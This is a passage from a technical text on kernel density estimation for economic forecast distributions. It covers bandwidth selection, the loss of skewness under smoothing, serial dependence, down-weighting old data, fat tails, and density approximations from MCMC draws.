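In the two-regime economy, the best bandwidth from the formula above is $1.71\,n^{-1/5}$. The simple rule gives $2.47\,n^{-1/5}$, which is 45% too wide and raises the integrated squared error by about 43%. The robust rule gives $1.64\,n^{-1/5}$, which is 4% too narrow. Programs also combine the constants differently. *critband* (2026), which describes a Python package for counting peaks, uses 1.06 with the robust measure of spread. A forecaster who reports only "Silverman's rule" could therefore mean bandwidths that differ by 18% or more.

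The Sheather–Jones plug-in computes the curvature term $R(f'')$ from a pilot kernel estimate of the density and puts the result into the formula for $h^*$. The pilot bandwidth depends on $h$, so the program solves an equation for the value of $h$ that is consistent with its own pilot. The method assumes a Gaussian density only in the rules that start the pilot stage. *Kernel Density Estimation and Convolution Revisited* (2025) notes that the method is now generally recommended, and *Kernel Density Estimation by Spectral Decomposition* (2026) calls it "long the reference standard". But it assumes a smoother density than cross-validation does. According to Sheather, its bandwidths centre near the best value when the density is easy to estimate, but are too wide when the curvature varies a lot from place to place.

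Cross-validation makes no reference to a Gaussian. The program leaves out one observation at a time and checks how well the others predict it. Least-squares cross-validation minimises an estimate of the integrated squared error. Likelihood cross-validation instead maximises the average log score,

$$\text{CV}(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\hat f_{-i}(x_i),$$

where $\hat f_{-i}$ is the estimate made without $x_i$. This freedom from assumptions makes the selected bandwidth erratic. Sheather applied least-squares cross-validation to 500 draws from a standard Gaussian, for which the best bandwidth was 0.315. It chose 0.059, and the resulting curve had many peaks although the true density has one. The Sheather–Jones bandwidth for the same draws was 0.277.

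Likelihood cross-validation, by contrast, tends to choose too wide a bandwidth when one observation lies far from the others. With a narrow bandwidth, the density estimated from the other observations is close to zero at the isolated one, and taking the logarithm penalizes this heavily. For the eight forecast errors, the rule chooses a bandwidth of about 1.6, compared with about 0.9 without the −4.0. A single slump therefore nearly doubles the bandwidth applied to ordinary quarters.

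| Rule | Main assumption | Bandwidth for the eight errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Silverman | The data are Gaussian | 1.17 |
| Robust Silverman | The data are roughly Gaussian apart from outliers | 0.70 |
| Oversmoothed, $1.144\,s\,n^{-1/5}$ | The density is the smoothest one with this standard deviation | 1.26 |
| Least-squares cross-validation | Observations are independent | 1.2 |
| Likelihood cross-validation | Observations are independent and none is isolated | 1.6 |

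Only the robust rule leaves the second peak near −4.0, which becomes a shoulder under the other four, but the estimated chance of an error below −3 ranges only from about 12% to 14% across the table. Peaks depend on the slope of the curve, which is much harder to estimate than the area under it, so a forecaster can trust a tail probability more than a number of regimes inferred from the peaks. Estimating the area also requires less smoothing. Oryshchenko (2011), in *Essays in Econometrics*, points out that the best bandwidth for a distribution function shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$. A bandwidth that suits the density may therefore be too wide for quantiles and PITs.

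As a simple safeguard, the forecaster can draw the density at several bandwidths. With a Gaussian kernel, the number of peaks never increases as the bandwidth rises, so the forecaster can see the bandwidth at which a peak disappears. Formal tests for extra peaks use the same property. Sheather describes a procedure that starts with the oversmoothed bandwidth and repeatedly divides it by 1.05 until local noise appears near the peaks.

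### A rule learned from small samples

The classical rules perform worst in samples as short as those macroeconomic forecasters use. Liang and Du (2026), in *Amortized Bandwidth Learning for Kernel Density Estimation under Logarithmic Score*, used a small neural network to choose the bandwidth from the sample size, mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. They trained it on artificial samples of 5 to 256 observations from known densities to optimize the expected log score.

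Liang and Du first tested their network on Gaussian data, where Silverman's rule should do best. Across 30,000 samples at each size, a simplified network that used only the sample size and standard deviation had a better average log score than Silverman's rule, Sheather–Jones and least-squares cross-validation. Its lead remained clear up to at least 50 observations. Liang and Du attribute the classical rules' poor scores to samples in which several observations lie close together by chance. The rules then give a very narrow bandwidth, and the estimate assigns almost no density to ordinary outcomes. The full network had a larger lead on ten families of densities that included skewed, fat-tailed and multimodal ones. Networks trained only on random mixtures of Gaussians also had a large lead on those families.

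The evidence is less direct for macroeconomic tails. All the samples were independent draws, and in the tests with varied shapes Liang and Du cut the densities off at the ends of a fixed interval. Otherwise, rare outcomes far from the centre would have made the network smooth too much, as the −4.0 does with likelihood cross-validation. They report that the rules ranked much the same when scored on the full densities, but a forecaster who cares mainly about slumps would want a network trained on the full densities too.

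### How much skewness survives smoothing

Even a perfectly chosen bandwidth changes the shape of the distribution. A draw from a kernel density is a randomly chosen data point plus $h$ times an independent draw from the kernel, so each cumulant of the density is the sum of the cumulants of these two parts. The second cumulant is the variance, the third is the third moment around the mean, and the fourth is the fourth moment around the mean minus three times the squared variance. A Gaussian has no cumulants beyond the second, so a Gaussian kernel adds the $h^2$ noted earlier to the variance and does not change the third and fourth cumulants.

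Skewness and excess kurtosis divide those cumulants by powers of the variance, so both shrink:

$$\text{skewness}_{\hat f}=\frac{\text{skewness}_{\text{data}}}{(1+h^2/s^2)^{3/2}},\qquad \text{excess kurtosis}_{\hat f}=\frac{\text{excess kurtosis}_{\text{data}}}{(1+h^2/s^2)^{2}}.$$

Under the simple Silverman rule, $h/s$ depends only on the sample size, so the loss is the same for every series of a given length.

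| Observations | Bandwidth as a share of $s$ | Skewness that survives | Excess kurtosis that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.51 | 71% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.42 | 78% | 72% |
| 265 (quarterly data since 1960) | 0.35 | 84% | 80% |
| 10,000 (simulated draws) | 0.17 | 96% | 95% |

The loss of skewness and kurtosis hardly matters for simulated draws but is serious for past errors. Suppose a forecaster has 40 observations from the two-regime economy, and their moments happen to match the true ones exactly. The kernel density would still have skewness of about −0.8 instead of −1.2, and excess kurtosis of 1.3 instead of 2.1.

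The kernel estimate loses asymmetry mostly because it overstates the upper tail. With this bandwidth, the average estimated chance of growth above 6% is 2.9%, compared with a true 0.8%. The estimated chance of growth below −4% is 3.5%, close to the true 3.2%, but the chance of growth below zero rises from 16% to 20%. Smoothing spreads the tall, narrow part of the density, which comes mostly from normal times, in both directions. A treasury using this estimate would get the cost of its loan guarantees roughly right, but a central bank comparing upside and downside risks would be misled.

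Jones (1991), in *On correcting for variance inflation in kernel density estimation*, takes up the problem of the extra variance. A variance-corrected estimate pulls every data point towards the sample mean $\bar x$ and narrows the bumps by the same factor:

$$\hat f_{c}(y)=\frac{1}{n\lambda h}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{y-\bar x-\lambda(x_i-\bar x)}{\lambda h}\right),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+h^2/s^2}}.$$

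The density then has the same variance as the data, exactly so if $s^2$ is computed by dividing by $n$ rather than $n-1$. The correction does not correct skewness or excess kurtosis, because rescaling the whole distribution changes neither, so the percentages in the table still apply. It also moves the data. For the eight errors with a bandwidth of 0.8, the bump for the slump shifts from −4.0 to −3.6.

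Oryshchenko builds known moments into the estimate another way, by replacing the equal weights $1/n$ with weights chosen to satisfy conditions on the moments, for example that the mean equals a given value. He shows that the resulting density comes closer to satisfying those conditions and has a lower variance. This would suit a central bank that wants the density centred on its published forecast. A condition on skewness is harder to justify, since the bank would usually have to estimate it from the same few observations.

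### When neighbouring quarters resemble each other

The derivation of the best bandwidth assumed independent observations. Growth and inflation are autocorrelated, meaning that high values tend to follow high values, and errors in forecasts several quarters ahead overlap. The variance of the estimate then has a second part:

$$\text{variance}\approx\frac{R(K)f(y)}{nh}+\frac2n\sum_{j\ge1}\bigl[f_j(y,y)-f(y)^2\bigr],$$

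where $f_j$ is the joint density of two values $j$ quarters apart. The bandwidth does not appear in the second part, and in a very large sample with a narrow bandwidth the first part dominates. This is why Claeskens and Hall can list many results in which kernel estimates of dependent data converge as fast as those of independent data. Hall, Lahiri and Truong (1995), in *On bandwidth choice for density estimation with dependent data*, found that the best large-sample bandwidth for independent data remains a good choice even for some strongly dependent series.

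Serial correlation can make the density estimate imprecise even when the bandwidth is about right. For 100 quarters of a Gaussian series smoothed with Silverman's simple rule, a correlation of 0.35 between neighbouring quarters, as quarterly growth might have, makes the variance of the estimate at the mean about 12% higher than with independent data. A correlation of 0.9, which is more typical of annual inflation measured every quarter, makes the variance 5.6 times as high. The 100 quarters then determine the height of the density at the mean about as precisely as 18 independent ones would.

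Autocorrelation also undermines cross-validation, because leaving out one quarter does not remove its information from the sample. With a correlation of 0.9, values in neighbouring quarters typically differ by about a third as much as values in two quarters picked at random. The neighbours therefore predict the missing value very well, and the procedure favours a bandwidth that is too narrow. Hart and Vieu, in *Data-Driven Bandwidth Choice for Density Estimation Based on Dependent Data*, proved that leaving out one observation is still optimal in the limit when the dependence fades fast enough. But their simulations showed that other leave-out methods can do better in finite samples with strong correlation. For four-quarter-ahead forecasts, leaving out at least three quarters on either side would remove the direct overlap between forecast errors.

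Recent work extends data-driven bandwidth selection to more complicated problems with dependent data. *Adaptive estimation in regression models for weakly dependent data and explanatory variables* (2026) estimates a regression as the ratio of two kernel estimates and selects a separate bandwidth for each. Less is known about choosing bandwidths for extremes. *Conditional Extreme Value Estimation for Dependent Time Series* (2025) offers four methods, including two based on Sheather–Jones, and notes that apparently no one had examined the properties of a leave-one-out method for tail probabilities under dependence.

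### Letting old data fade

The order of the observations matters in another way, because an error from the 1970s may say little about risks today. Harvey and Oryshchenko (2012), in *Kernel density estimation for time series data*, give recent observations more weight. In the exponential version, which Oryshchenko's thesis sets out in detail, the weight of observation $i$ in the density at time $t$ is

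$$w_{t,i}=\frac{1-\omega}{1-\omega^t}\,\omega^{t-i},$$

with a discount factor $\omega$ between 0 and 1. Once the sample is long, updating is simple. Each new observation adds a bump with weight $1-\omega$, and the program multiplies the old density by $\omega$. With $\omega=0.95$ in quarterly data, an observation from ten years ago has 13% of the weight of the latest one. A crisis thus fades gradually instead of dropping out all at once, as it does from a rolling window.

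Oryshchenko chooses $\omega$ and $h$ together by maximising the average log score of one-step-ahead forecasts, each of which uses only earlier observations. A shortcut keeps Silverman's rule but replaces $n$ with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would be as informative. If the distribution is constant, this is $1/\sum w_i^2$, or about $(1+\omega)/(1-\omega)$, which comes to 39 quarters for $\omega=0.95$. Oryshchenko uses the smaller figure $1/(1-\omega)$, or 20 quarters, which he derives from a model whose level drifts over time. In his examples, the bandwidths that maximised the log score were usually close to those given by Silverman's rule with this smaller sample size.

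Discounting therefore makes the shape of the distribution harder to see. With an effective sample of 20 quarters, the simple rule preserves only 65% of the skewness and 56% of the excess kurtosis, however long the full record is.

Oryshchenko tested the method on 9,597 daily returns on the NASDAQ stock index from 1971 to 2009, far more observations than a macroeconomic series provides. The estimated discount factor was 0.9928, so $1/(1-\omega)$ was about 139 trading days. The estimated quantiles followed the broad changes in volatility, but a hump in the histogram of PITs showed that the densities were too wide, and Oryshchenko suggests that the bandwidth may have been too large. Some predictable movement in volatility also remained. Harvey and Oryshchenko conclude that the method can track a distribution only if it changes fairly slowly, and that the forecaster may need to model the changing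 mean and variance separately. By contrast, *A brief survey on the choice of parameters*, by Semeyutin and O'Neill, reports that exponential weights gave accurate densities for most of the financial series they studied without separate modelling of the mean and variance, provided that a computationally heavy least-squares method chose the parameters.

Vallarino (2024), in *Dynamic kernel models*, tested weighted kernels on quarterly US GDP growth from 1947 to 2019. He identifies a weakness in the fixed bandwidth. With a kernel of unit variance, the variance of the forecast is

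$$h^2+\sum_i w_i(y_i-\hat\mu)^2,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the weighted mean. The variance can therefore never fall below $h^2$, even in the calmest period, and a bandwidth wide enough for turbulent quarters is too wide for quiet ones. Vallarino lets the bandwidth move with recent forecast errors. In his simplest version,

$$h_{t+1}^2=c+\beta h_t^2+\alpha\varepsilon_t^2,$$

so a large error $\varepsilon_t$ in the latest quarter widens every bump in the next forecast. Other versions respond more to negative errors or limit the influence of outliers. He also tried weights that drop quickly at first but leave a long tail of small weights on old data.

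He made one-quarter-ahead forecasts for the period after early 1980 and compared their CRPS with that of a mixture of two autoregressions whose variances change over time.

| Kernel density | CRPS relative to the benchmark | CRPS with emphasis on low growth |
|---|---|---|
| All past quarters weighted equally | 10.5% worse | 9.4% worse |
| Exponential weights, fixed bandwidth | 2.6% worse | 8.0% worse |
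| Exponential weights, moving bandwidth that limits outliers | 0.8% better | 4.8% worse |
| Long-tailed weights, the same moving bandwidth | 4.7% better | 0.5% better |

Weighting recent quarters more heavily removed most of the overall disadvantage, but little of the disadvantage for low growth. For low growth, the fixed bandwidth with exponential weights was still significantly worse than the benchmark (p = 0.01), and the best of the moving bandwidths only matched it. The overall gain of 4.7% was significant (p = 0.03), but it is the best result from sixteen combinations of weights and bandwidths. Part of the improvement comes from a better-centred forecast, because the weights determine the mean of the density as well as its shape.

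### A long sample or a stable one

A forecaster can also discard the data from before a known break. Suppose a series has 100 older quarters and 60 recent ones, all independent and Gaussian with the same mean, but the older quarters were more volatile. The forecaster estimates today's density from either the recent quarters or the full sample, using the simple Silverman rule to set the bandwidth. The recent quarters alone give a mean integrated squared error of 0.0078, in units where the recent standard deviation is one. Using all 160 quarters lowers the error to 0.0060 if the older standard deviation was 10% higher, but raises it to 0.0090 if it was 20% higher and to 0.040 if it was twice as high. On this criterion, a 20% difference in standard deviation is enough to justify discarding the 100 older quarters.

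However, the criterion depends mostly on accuracy in the centre of the distribution, while old data are most valuable in the tail. If each quarter independently has a 3% chance of a slump, the probability that a sample contains none is 16% for 60 quarters and under 1% for 160. The shorter sample may therefore estimate the density well for ordinary quarters but provide no information about slumps, so the forecaster would have to guess the density beyond the observed range.

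As a compromise, the forecaster can divide each past error by the volatility at the time, apply the kernel to all the rescaled errors, and then multiply by today's volatility. Oryshchenko did something similar with the NASDAQ returns, using a GARCH model, in which large shocks raise the volatility expected the next day. For the series above, rescaling would use all 160 quarters to estimate the density's shape and mainly the most recent 60 to estimate its scale. This assumes that the break changed only the size of the shocks. If slumps have also become rarer relative to ordinary fluctuations, today's density will overstate their probability, and 60 quarters are too few to detect the change.

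## Can a kernel estimate reproduce fat tails?

A kernel estimate can reproduce fat tails within the range of the data, to the extent that the sample size and bandwidth allow. Outside that range, the shape of the tail depends on the kernel, and the usual Gaussian kernel gives a thinner tail than a Gaussian fitted to the same data.

### Beyond the lowest observation

Let $x_{(1)}$ be the lowest of $n$ observations. Far below it, the other bumps contribute almost nothing, so

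$$\hat f(y)\approx\frac{1}{nh}K\!\left(\frac{y-x_{(1)}}{h}\right).$$

With a Gaussian kernel, the tail of the kernel estimate falls off like a Gaussian with standard deviation $h$. The standard deviation $s$ of the data is usually at least twice $h$, so a Gaussian fitted to the data has a tail that falls off more slowly than the kernel estimate's, even when the data have positive excess kurtosis.

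Suppose 100 values are spaced as in a typical Gaussian sample, with standard deviation $s$ and the lowest value $2.5s$ below the mean. Silverman's simple rule gives a bandwidth of $h=0.42s$. If the next outcome is $4.5s$ below the mean, it is $2s$, or 4.74 bandwidths, from the nearest observation. For growth with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points, that would be a year of −7%. The Gaussian kernel's height at that distance is $5.3\times10^{-6}$, and dividing by $nh=42.2s$ gives a density of about $1.3\times10^{-7}/s$. The fitted Gaussian gives $1.6\times10^{-5}/s$, over 100 times as much.

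The log scores are −15.9 for the kernel estimate and −11.0 for the Gaussian. In the two-regime economy, the correct density beat the Gaussian by an average of only 0.12 per forecast. At that rate, it would take 40 forecasts, or ten years of quarterly data, to make up the 4.8 points lost on this one outcome.

The kernel estimate gives roughly the right probability that the next outcome falls below every observation in the sample. If the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, the next one is below the lowest of 100 with probability 1/101, or about 1%, whatever the distribution. The kernel estimate puts 0.9% of its probability there, but nearly all of it just below the lowest observation. Only 0.01% lies more than 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 0.31% for a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance.

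### Matching the kernel to the tail

The expected log score that a forecaster loses by using $\hat f$ instead of the true density $f$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\int f(y)\,\ln\frac{f(y)}{\hat f(y)}\,dy.$$

With a Gaussian kernel, $-\ln\hat f(y)$ grows in proportion to $y^2$ outside the data, so the expected log loss for a given sample and bandwidth is finite only if the true distribution has a finite variance. A Student-t distribution has a finite variance only if it has more than 2 degrees of freedom. Mitchell and Weale estimated 2.4 for pre-pandemic UK growth errors, only just above this limit.

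*Use of Cross-validation Bayes Factors to Test Equality of Two Densities*, a 2020 paper on comparing two samples, considers a case below the limit, the Cauchy distribution, which is a Student-t with 1 degree of freedom. A Gaussian kernel then has an infinite expected loss, and likelihood cross-validation chooses ever wider bandwidths as the sample grows. Narrow kernels centred on the other observations give an isolated observation almost no density, which is also why cross-validation nearly doubled the bandwidth for the eight forecast errors.

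Hall (1987) showed in *On Kullback-Leibler Loss and Density Estimation* that the tails of both the kernel and the true density strongly affect Kullback-Leibler loss in large samples. Likelihood cross-validation generally finds a bandwidth of the right order of magnitude, but it minimises the loss in large samples only if the kernel suits the tails of the true density. In a companion paper, *On the use of compactly supported density estimates in problems of discrimination* (1987), Hall called kernels with bounded support, such as the Epanechnikov, an unwise choice for this purpose and showed that they can make the loss infinite when likelihood cross-validation sets the bandwidth.

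Some later theory avoids the problem by assumption. *Nonparametric estimation of a multivariate density under Kullback-Leibler loss with ISDE* (2022) considers only densities that are defined on a bounded region and stay above a positive minimum there. Growth and inflation have no natural bounds, and their densities approach zero in the tails.

### Fatter tails from the same 100 values

Forecasters can give a kernel estimate fatter tails in several ways. The table shows four of them applied to the 100 values above, with the fitted Gaussian and a Student-t distribution for comparison.

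| Density | Height at −4.5 (units of $1/s$) | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 0.00000013 | −15.9 |
| Fitted Gaussian | 0.000016 | −11.0 |
| Student-t kernel, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.00007 | −9.5 |
| Kernel centre with a Pareto tail, $\xi=0.2$ | 0.0003 | −8.0 |
| Gaussian kernel, adaptive bandwidth | 0.0011 | −6.8 |
| Gaussian kernel on transformed data | 0.0014 | −6.6 |
| Student-t distribution, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.0011 | −6.9 |

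**Student-t kernels.** The simplest change is to use a fat-tailed kernel. The Student-t bumps in the table have the same standard deviation as the Gaussian ones. Far from the data, each falls in proportion to $|y|^{-6}$, and so does their average, so the thickness of the estimated tail comes from the forecaster's choice of 5 degrees of freedom. The two tails also become equally high far enough out, however skewed the data are, so the estimate loses its asymmetry in the region that matters most for severe slumps. A fat-tailed kernel may also be less reliable when the true tails are light. *Use of Cross-validation Bayes Factors to Test Equality of Two Densities* reports simulations in which the Gaussian kernel gave somewhat more stable results in that case, but it states a strong preference for a fat-tailed kernel when the tails are uncertain.

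**Adaptive bandwidths.** Another option is to widen the bumps where observations are sparse. In the version that Silverman describes, the forecaster first computes an ordinary kernel estimate $\tilde f$ and then gives each observation its own bandwidth,

$$h_i=h\left[\frac{\tilde f(x_i)}{g}\right]^{-1/2},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of $\tilde f$ over the observations. The lowest of the 100 values gets a bandwidth three times the usual one. This raises the density at −4.5 to 0.0011, but about 85% of that comes from a single observation, and without it the density would be only about 0.0002. The bumps are also still Gaussian. At 8 standard deviations below the mean, the estimate is again over 100 times lower than the Student-t density.

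Nearest-neighbour estimators adapt similarly, using the distance from $y$ to, say, the tenth-nearest observation as the window width. *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (2020) explains that this gives more bias but less variance in the tail than a fixed bandwidth. For sufficiently heavy tails, a truncated version of the estimator converges faster than a fixed-bandwidth kernel. For lighter tails, the two converge at the same rate apart from a logarithmic factor, so the nearest-neighbour estimator won't necessarily converge faster for every fat-tailed series.

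**Transforming the data.** The forecaster can also apply a function $T$ that pulls in extreme values, estimate the density $\hat g$ of the transformed data, and convert back:

$$\hat f(y)=\hat g\bigl(T(y)\bigr)\,T'(y).$$

Broniatowski and colleagues (1989), in *On the relationship between stability of extreme order statistics and convergence*, suggested transforming or truncating the data because the tails can strongly affect a bandwidth chosen from the data. The table uses the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is close to a straight line near zero, grows like a logarithm for large values and also works for negative growth. In the original units, the effective bandwidth is $0.34s$ at the mean and $0.90s$ at the lowest observation. The transformation acts much like an adaptive bandwidth, except that the forecaster decides in advance how quickly the bumps widen. The estimate is very sensitive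 to that decision, since halving the values before transforming them lowers the density at −4.5 from 0.0014 to 0.0002.

**A parametric tail.** Finally, the forecaster can keep the kernel estimate in the centre and fit a separate distribution beyond a threshold. A common choice is the generalised Pareto distribution, under which the probability of falling more than $z$ below the threshold, given that the outcome is below it, is

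$$\left(1+\frac{\xi z}{b}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale is $b$, and a larger $\xi$ means a fatter tail. Only seven of the 100 values lie below the threshold of −1.5, so the standard error of a maximum likelihood estimate of $\xi$ is roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt7$, or 0.45 when $\xi=0.2$. If the forecaster keeps the average distance below the threshold fixed, moving $\xi$ from 0 to 0.5 raises the density at −4.5 from 0.00007 to 0.0005. *Gamma-weibull kernel estimation of the heavy tailed densities* (Markovich, 2016) instead joins a gamma kernel near zero to a Weibull kernel further out, which can have a heavy tail. The method is for independent, nonnegative data, so it would suit the absolute size of forecast errors better than growth.

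Applied to the same 100 values, the four remedies give densities at −4.5 that differ by a factor of about 20 because the forecaster's assumptions differ. If the true distribution is Gaussian, the transformed estimate is about 85 times too high at that point. The sample is little help in choosing among the remedies, because the lowest of 100 values is typically 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for a Gaussian and about 2.9 for a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom.

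Bayesian kernel mixtures estimate the positions, widths and weights of the kernels from the data, but the type of kernel and the prior can still limit how thick the tails can be. *On Posterior Consistency of Tail Index for Bayesian Kernel Mixture Models* (2015) examines which kernels and priors allow a realistic range of tail thickness, and when the estimated thickness approaches the true one.

### Turning simulated draws into a density

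A forecasting model can produce thousands of draws, so its most extreme draw lies much further out than the lowest of 100 observations. But the bandwidth shrinks as the number of draws rises, and draws in the tail are still far apart. With 10,000 draws, Silverman's simple rule gives a bandwidth of $0.17s$. If two isolated draws are one standard deviation apart, the estimated density halfway between them is about 2% of its height at either draw. An outcome in that gap gets a poor log score for no economic reason.

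The forecaster also knows more about simulated draws than about past errors, because the model that produced the draws often has a known density at each step. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2019) studies how best to use this knowledge. It considers Bayesian forecasting, in which the model's parameters have a probability distribution instead of single estimated values. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces a sequence of parameter values $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ from that distribution, each depending on the one before. For each $\theta_i$, the forecaster can simulate an outcome $X_i$.

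They compared four ways to get a predictive density or distribution from this output.

- The mixture of parameters doesn't use the simulated outcomes. It averages the model's own densities over the parameter draws:

$$\hat f_{\text{MP}}(y)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}f(y\mid\theta_i).$$

- The empirical distribution function is the share of simulated outcomes at or below each value.
- The kernel estimate smooths the simulated outcomes.
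- The Gaussian approximation uses only their mean and standard deviation.

When the model is Gaussian given its parameters, the mixture is also an average of Gaussian bumps, but the model sets the width of each bump, and that width does not shrink as the number of draws grows. Parameter draws that imply high volatility give wide bumps, which can produce a fat tail.

In the two-regime economy, suppose a forecaster simulates 10,000 independent years and records the regime of each. To build the mixture, the forecaster has to estimate only the share of slumps. That estimate has a standard error equal to 2.4% of the true value, so the estimated density deep in the left tail has the same relative standard error. A kernel estimate from the same draws, using the simple Silverman rule, has a relative standard error of about 6% at −4% growth and 70% at −10%, because it uses only the few draws near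 each point.

### Which approximations converge

Krüger and colleagues call an approximation consistent for a given score if its expected score approaches that of the model's exact predictive distribution as the number of draws grows. An approximation can therefore be consistent even if the model forecasts badly. For all their results, they assume that the MCMC sequence is stationary and eventually explores the whole distribution of the parameters.

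| Method | Consistent for CRPS? | Consistent for the log score? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of parameters | Yes, if the mean is finite | Proved for continuous, positive densities on a bounded interval |
| Empirical distribution function | Yes, if the mean is finite | Not applicable, as it has no density |
| Kernel estimate | Yes, under the conditions for the log score | Proved on a bounded interval, with further conditions on the kernel, bandwidth and dependence between draws |
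| Gaussian approximation | Only if the exact distribution is Gaussian | Only if the exact distribution is Gaussian |

The restriction to a bounded interval excludes the unbounded tails for which Hall's results matter. Krüger and colleagues believe that the mixture is consistent under weaker conditions but could not prove it. They describe the extra conditions for the kernel as stringent and hard to check in practice.

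The CRPS avoids most of these difficulties because it needs no density. The forecaster can compute it directly from the simulated outcomes:

$$\text{CRPS}=A-\tfrac12B.$$

Here $A$ is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, and $B$ is the average distance between two draws, taken over all $m^2$ ordered pairs. An equivalent formula based on the sorted draws is much faster to compute. For the mixture, the exact calculation with 40,000 draws took about two minutes on a desktop processor, while numerical integration took less than 1.5 seconds. Across 2,368 comparisons, the two answers differed by at most $6.3\times10^{-7}$.

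### A simulation with a known answer

Krüger and colleagues measured the approximation errors in a simulation where they knew the exact predictive distribution. Each outcome was Gaussian with mean zero and a random variance that was correlated from one draw to the next, as in real MCMC output. Averaged over the variances, the outcomes followed a Student-t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and calculated each approximation's expected loss in log score and in CRPS relative to the exact distribution.

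The mixture was far more accurate than the other methods. With 150 draws, its median CRPS loss was lower than that of a kernel estimate based on 20,000 draws, and 50 draws were enough for the same result on the log score. The kernel's log score loss varied widely between repetitions, even in large samples. On CRPS, the kernel performed about as well as the empirical distribution function, so smoothing brought no clear benefit. The Gaussian approximation's error did not disappear as the number of draws grew.

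A different bandwidth rule would not have solved the kernel's problem. The comparison used a Gaussian kernel with Silverman's simple rule, and Sheather–Jones and cross-validation did slightly worse. The tails were also not especially fat. A Student-t with 14 degrees of freedom has excess kurtosis of 0.6, compared with 2.1 in the two-regime economy. The results were similar with 22 degrees of freedom and with weaker or stronger correlation between draws.

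Many forecasters thin their draws, for example by keeping only every tenth one, to reduce this correlation. About a quarter of the published studies that Krüger and colleagues surveyed reported thinning. In their simulations, using all 40,000 draws was always better than keeping 4,000. The difference was modest for the mixture but large for the kernel and the empirical distribution function. Thinning therefore makes sense mainly when storage or computing time is limited and the forecaster uses the mixture.

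### Forecasting US growth

The same study applied the methods to quarterly growth in US real GDP. In its model, growth depends on the previous quarter's growth, and the variance of the shocks switches between two levels:

$$y_t=\nu+\alpha y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim N(0,\eta_{s_t}^2),\qquad s_t\in\{1,2\}.$$

The unobserved state $s_t$ follows a Markov chain, so the probability of each state next quarter depends only on the current state. Krüger and colleagues made 74 one-quarter-ahead forecasts, for the second quarter of 1996 to the third quarter of 2014, using only the data available at each date. For every forecast they ran 16 MCMC chains, discarding the first 10,000 draws of each and keeping the next 40,000. The chains differed only in their random numbers, so any differences in average score between them were simulation noise.

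The mixture had the least noise on both scores at every number of draws, and its scores tended to be better. The kernel did poorly with few draws, when its average score varied substantially between chains. The empirical distribution function beat the kernel on CRPS. Forecasts two and three quarters ahead gave similar results. These results are less direct evidence about accuracy than the simulation, because nobody knows the exact predictive distribution and the 74 outcomes include only one deep recession. But they show that random variation in a kernel estimate can change a model's score, which is a problem when competing models have similar scores.

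The mixture requires a formula for the model's density given its parameters. For a forecast $k$ quarters ahead, the forecaster can often simulate the first $k-1$ quarters and use the formula only for the last. A more complicated quantity, such as the lowest growth rate over the next two years, may have no convenient formula. In that case, Krüger and colleagues recommend using the empirical distribution function and scoring it with CRPS. They consider kernel estimates unattractive for the log score in both theory and practice.

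An inconsistent approximation can occasionally forecast better than a consistent one. If a model's predictive densities are too narrow, for example, the extra variance from kernel smoothing may bring them closer to the true distribution. Krüger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but recommend using PIT histograms to detect such faults and then improving the model.

### Is a Gaussian approximation good enough?

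Forecasters often use the Gaussian approximation even though it is inconsistent. Krüger and colleagues found in their survey that most studies computed log scores from the mixture, while seven used a Gaussian fitted to the draws and six used a kernel estimate. They note that the inconsistency may not matter much for the log score, and that this agrees with the empirical findings of Warne, Coenen and Christoffel in *Marginalized predictive likelihood comparisons of linear Gaussian state-space models*.

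Warne and colleagues compared density forecasts for the euro area from 1999 to 2011. Their models included one built from economic theory, a Bayesian vector autoregression (which predicts each variable from past values of all the variables), a hybrid of the two and a random walk. The vector autoregression generally forecast best, but its forecasts became much worse when the Great Recession began, especially at longer horizons.

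The Gaussian approximation has a good chance of working in such models because they are linear and Gaussian once the parameters are known. Only uncertainty about the parameters can then make the predictive density non-Gaussian. If the parameter draws imply the same mean but different variances $\sigma_i^2$, the excess kurtosis is

$$\frac{3\,\text{Var}(\sigma_i^2)}{[E(\sigma_i^2)]^2}.$$

A constant variance estimated from 100 independent quarters has a relative standard error of about 14%, which gives the predictive density an excess kurtosis of only 0.06. A model whose volatility changes over time can produce much higher kurtosis.

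The drawback is that a Gaussian approximation changes what the log score measures. With $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of the draws, the score is

$$\text{LogS}=-\frac12\left[\ln 2\pi+\ln\hat\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{\hat\sigma^2}\right].$$

Apart from constants, this is the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which depends on the forecast only through its mean and variance. It is proper because forecasters who report their true beliefs get the best expected score, but not strictly proper because any other forecast with the same mean and variance scores equally well. Krüger and colleagues warn that researchers who use the Gaussian approximation are in effect using this score.

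In the two-regime economy, the correct density has a better log score than the Gaussian when growth is −4%. If a forecaster simulated many draws from each density and fitted a Gaussian to each set before scoring, both would get about the same score. The model with the correct risk of a slump would then score no better for its skewness or fat tail.

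## How can the density be made to depend on the state of the economy?

A kernel density built from past forecast errors has the same shape in calm markets as in a banking crisis. A conditional density lets the whole distribution of next quarter's growth depend on what the forecaster can observe today, such as current growth or the tightness of credit. A kernel estimate of this density gives more weight to past quarters that resembled the present one. It assumes no particular form for the relationship between the variables, but its estimates for a crisis rest on very few similar quarters.

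### A joint density divided by a marginal one

Let $x$ be the value of a predictor today and $y$ the outcome next quarter. The density of $y$ given $x$ is the joint density of the two divided by the marginal density of $x$:

$$f(y\mid x)=\frac{f(x,y)}{f_X(x)}.$$

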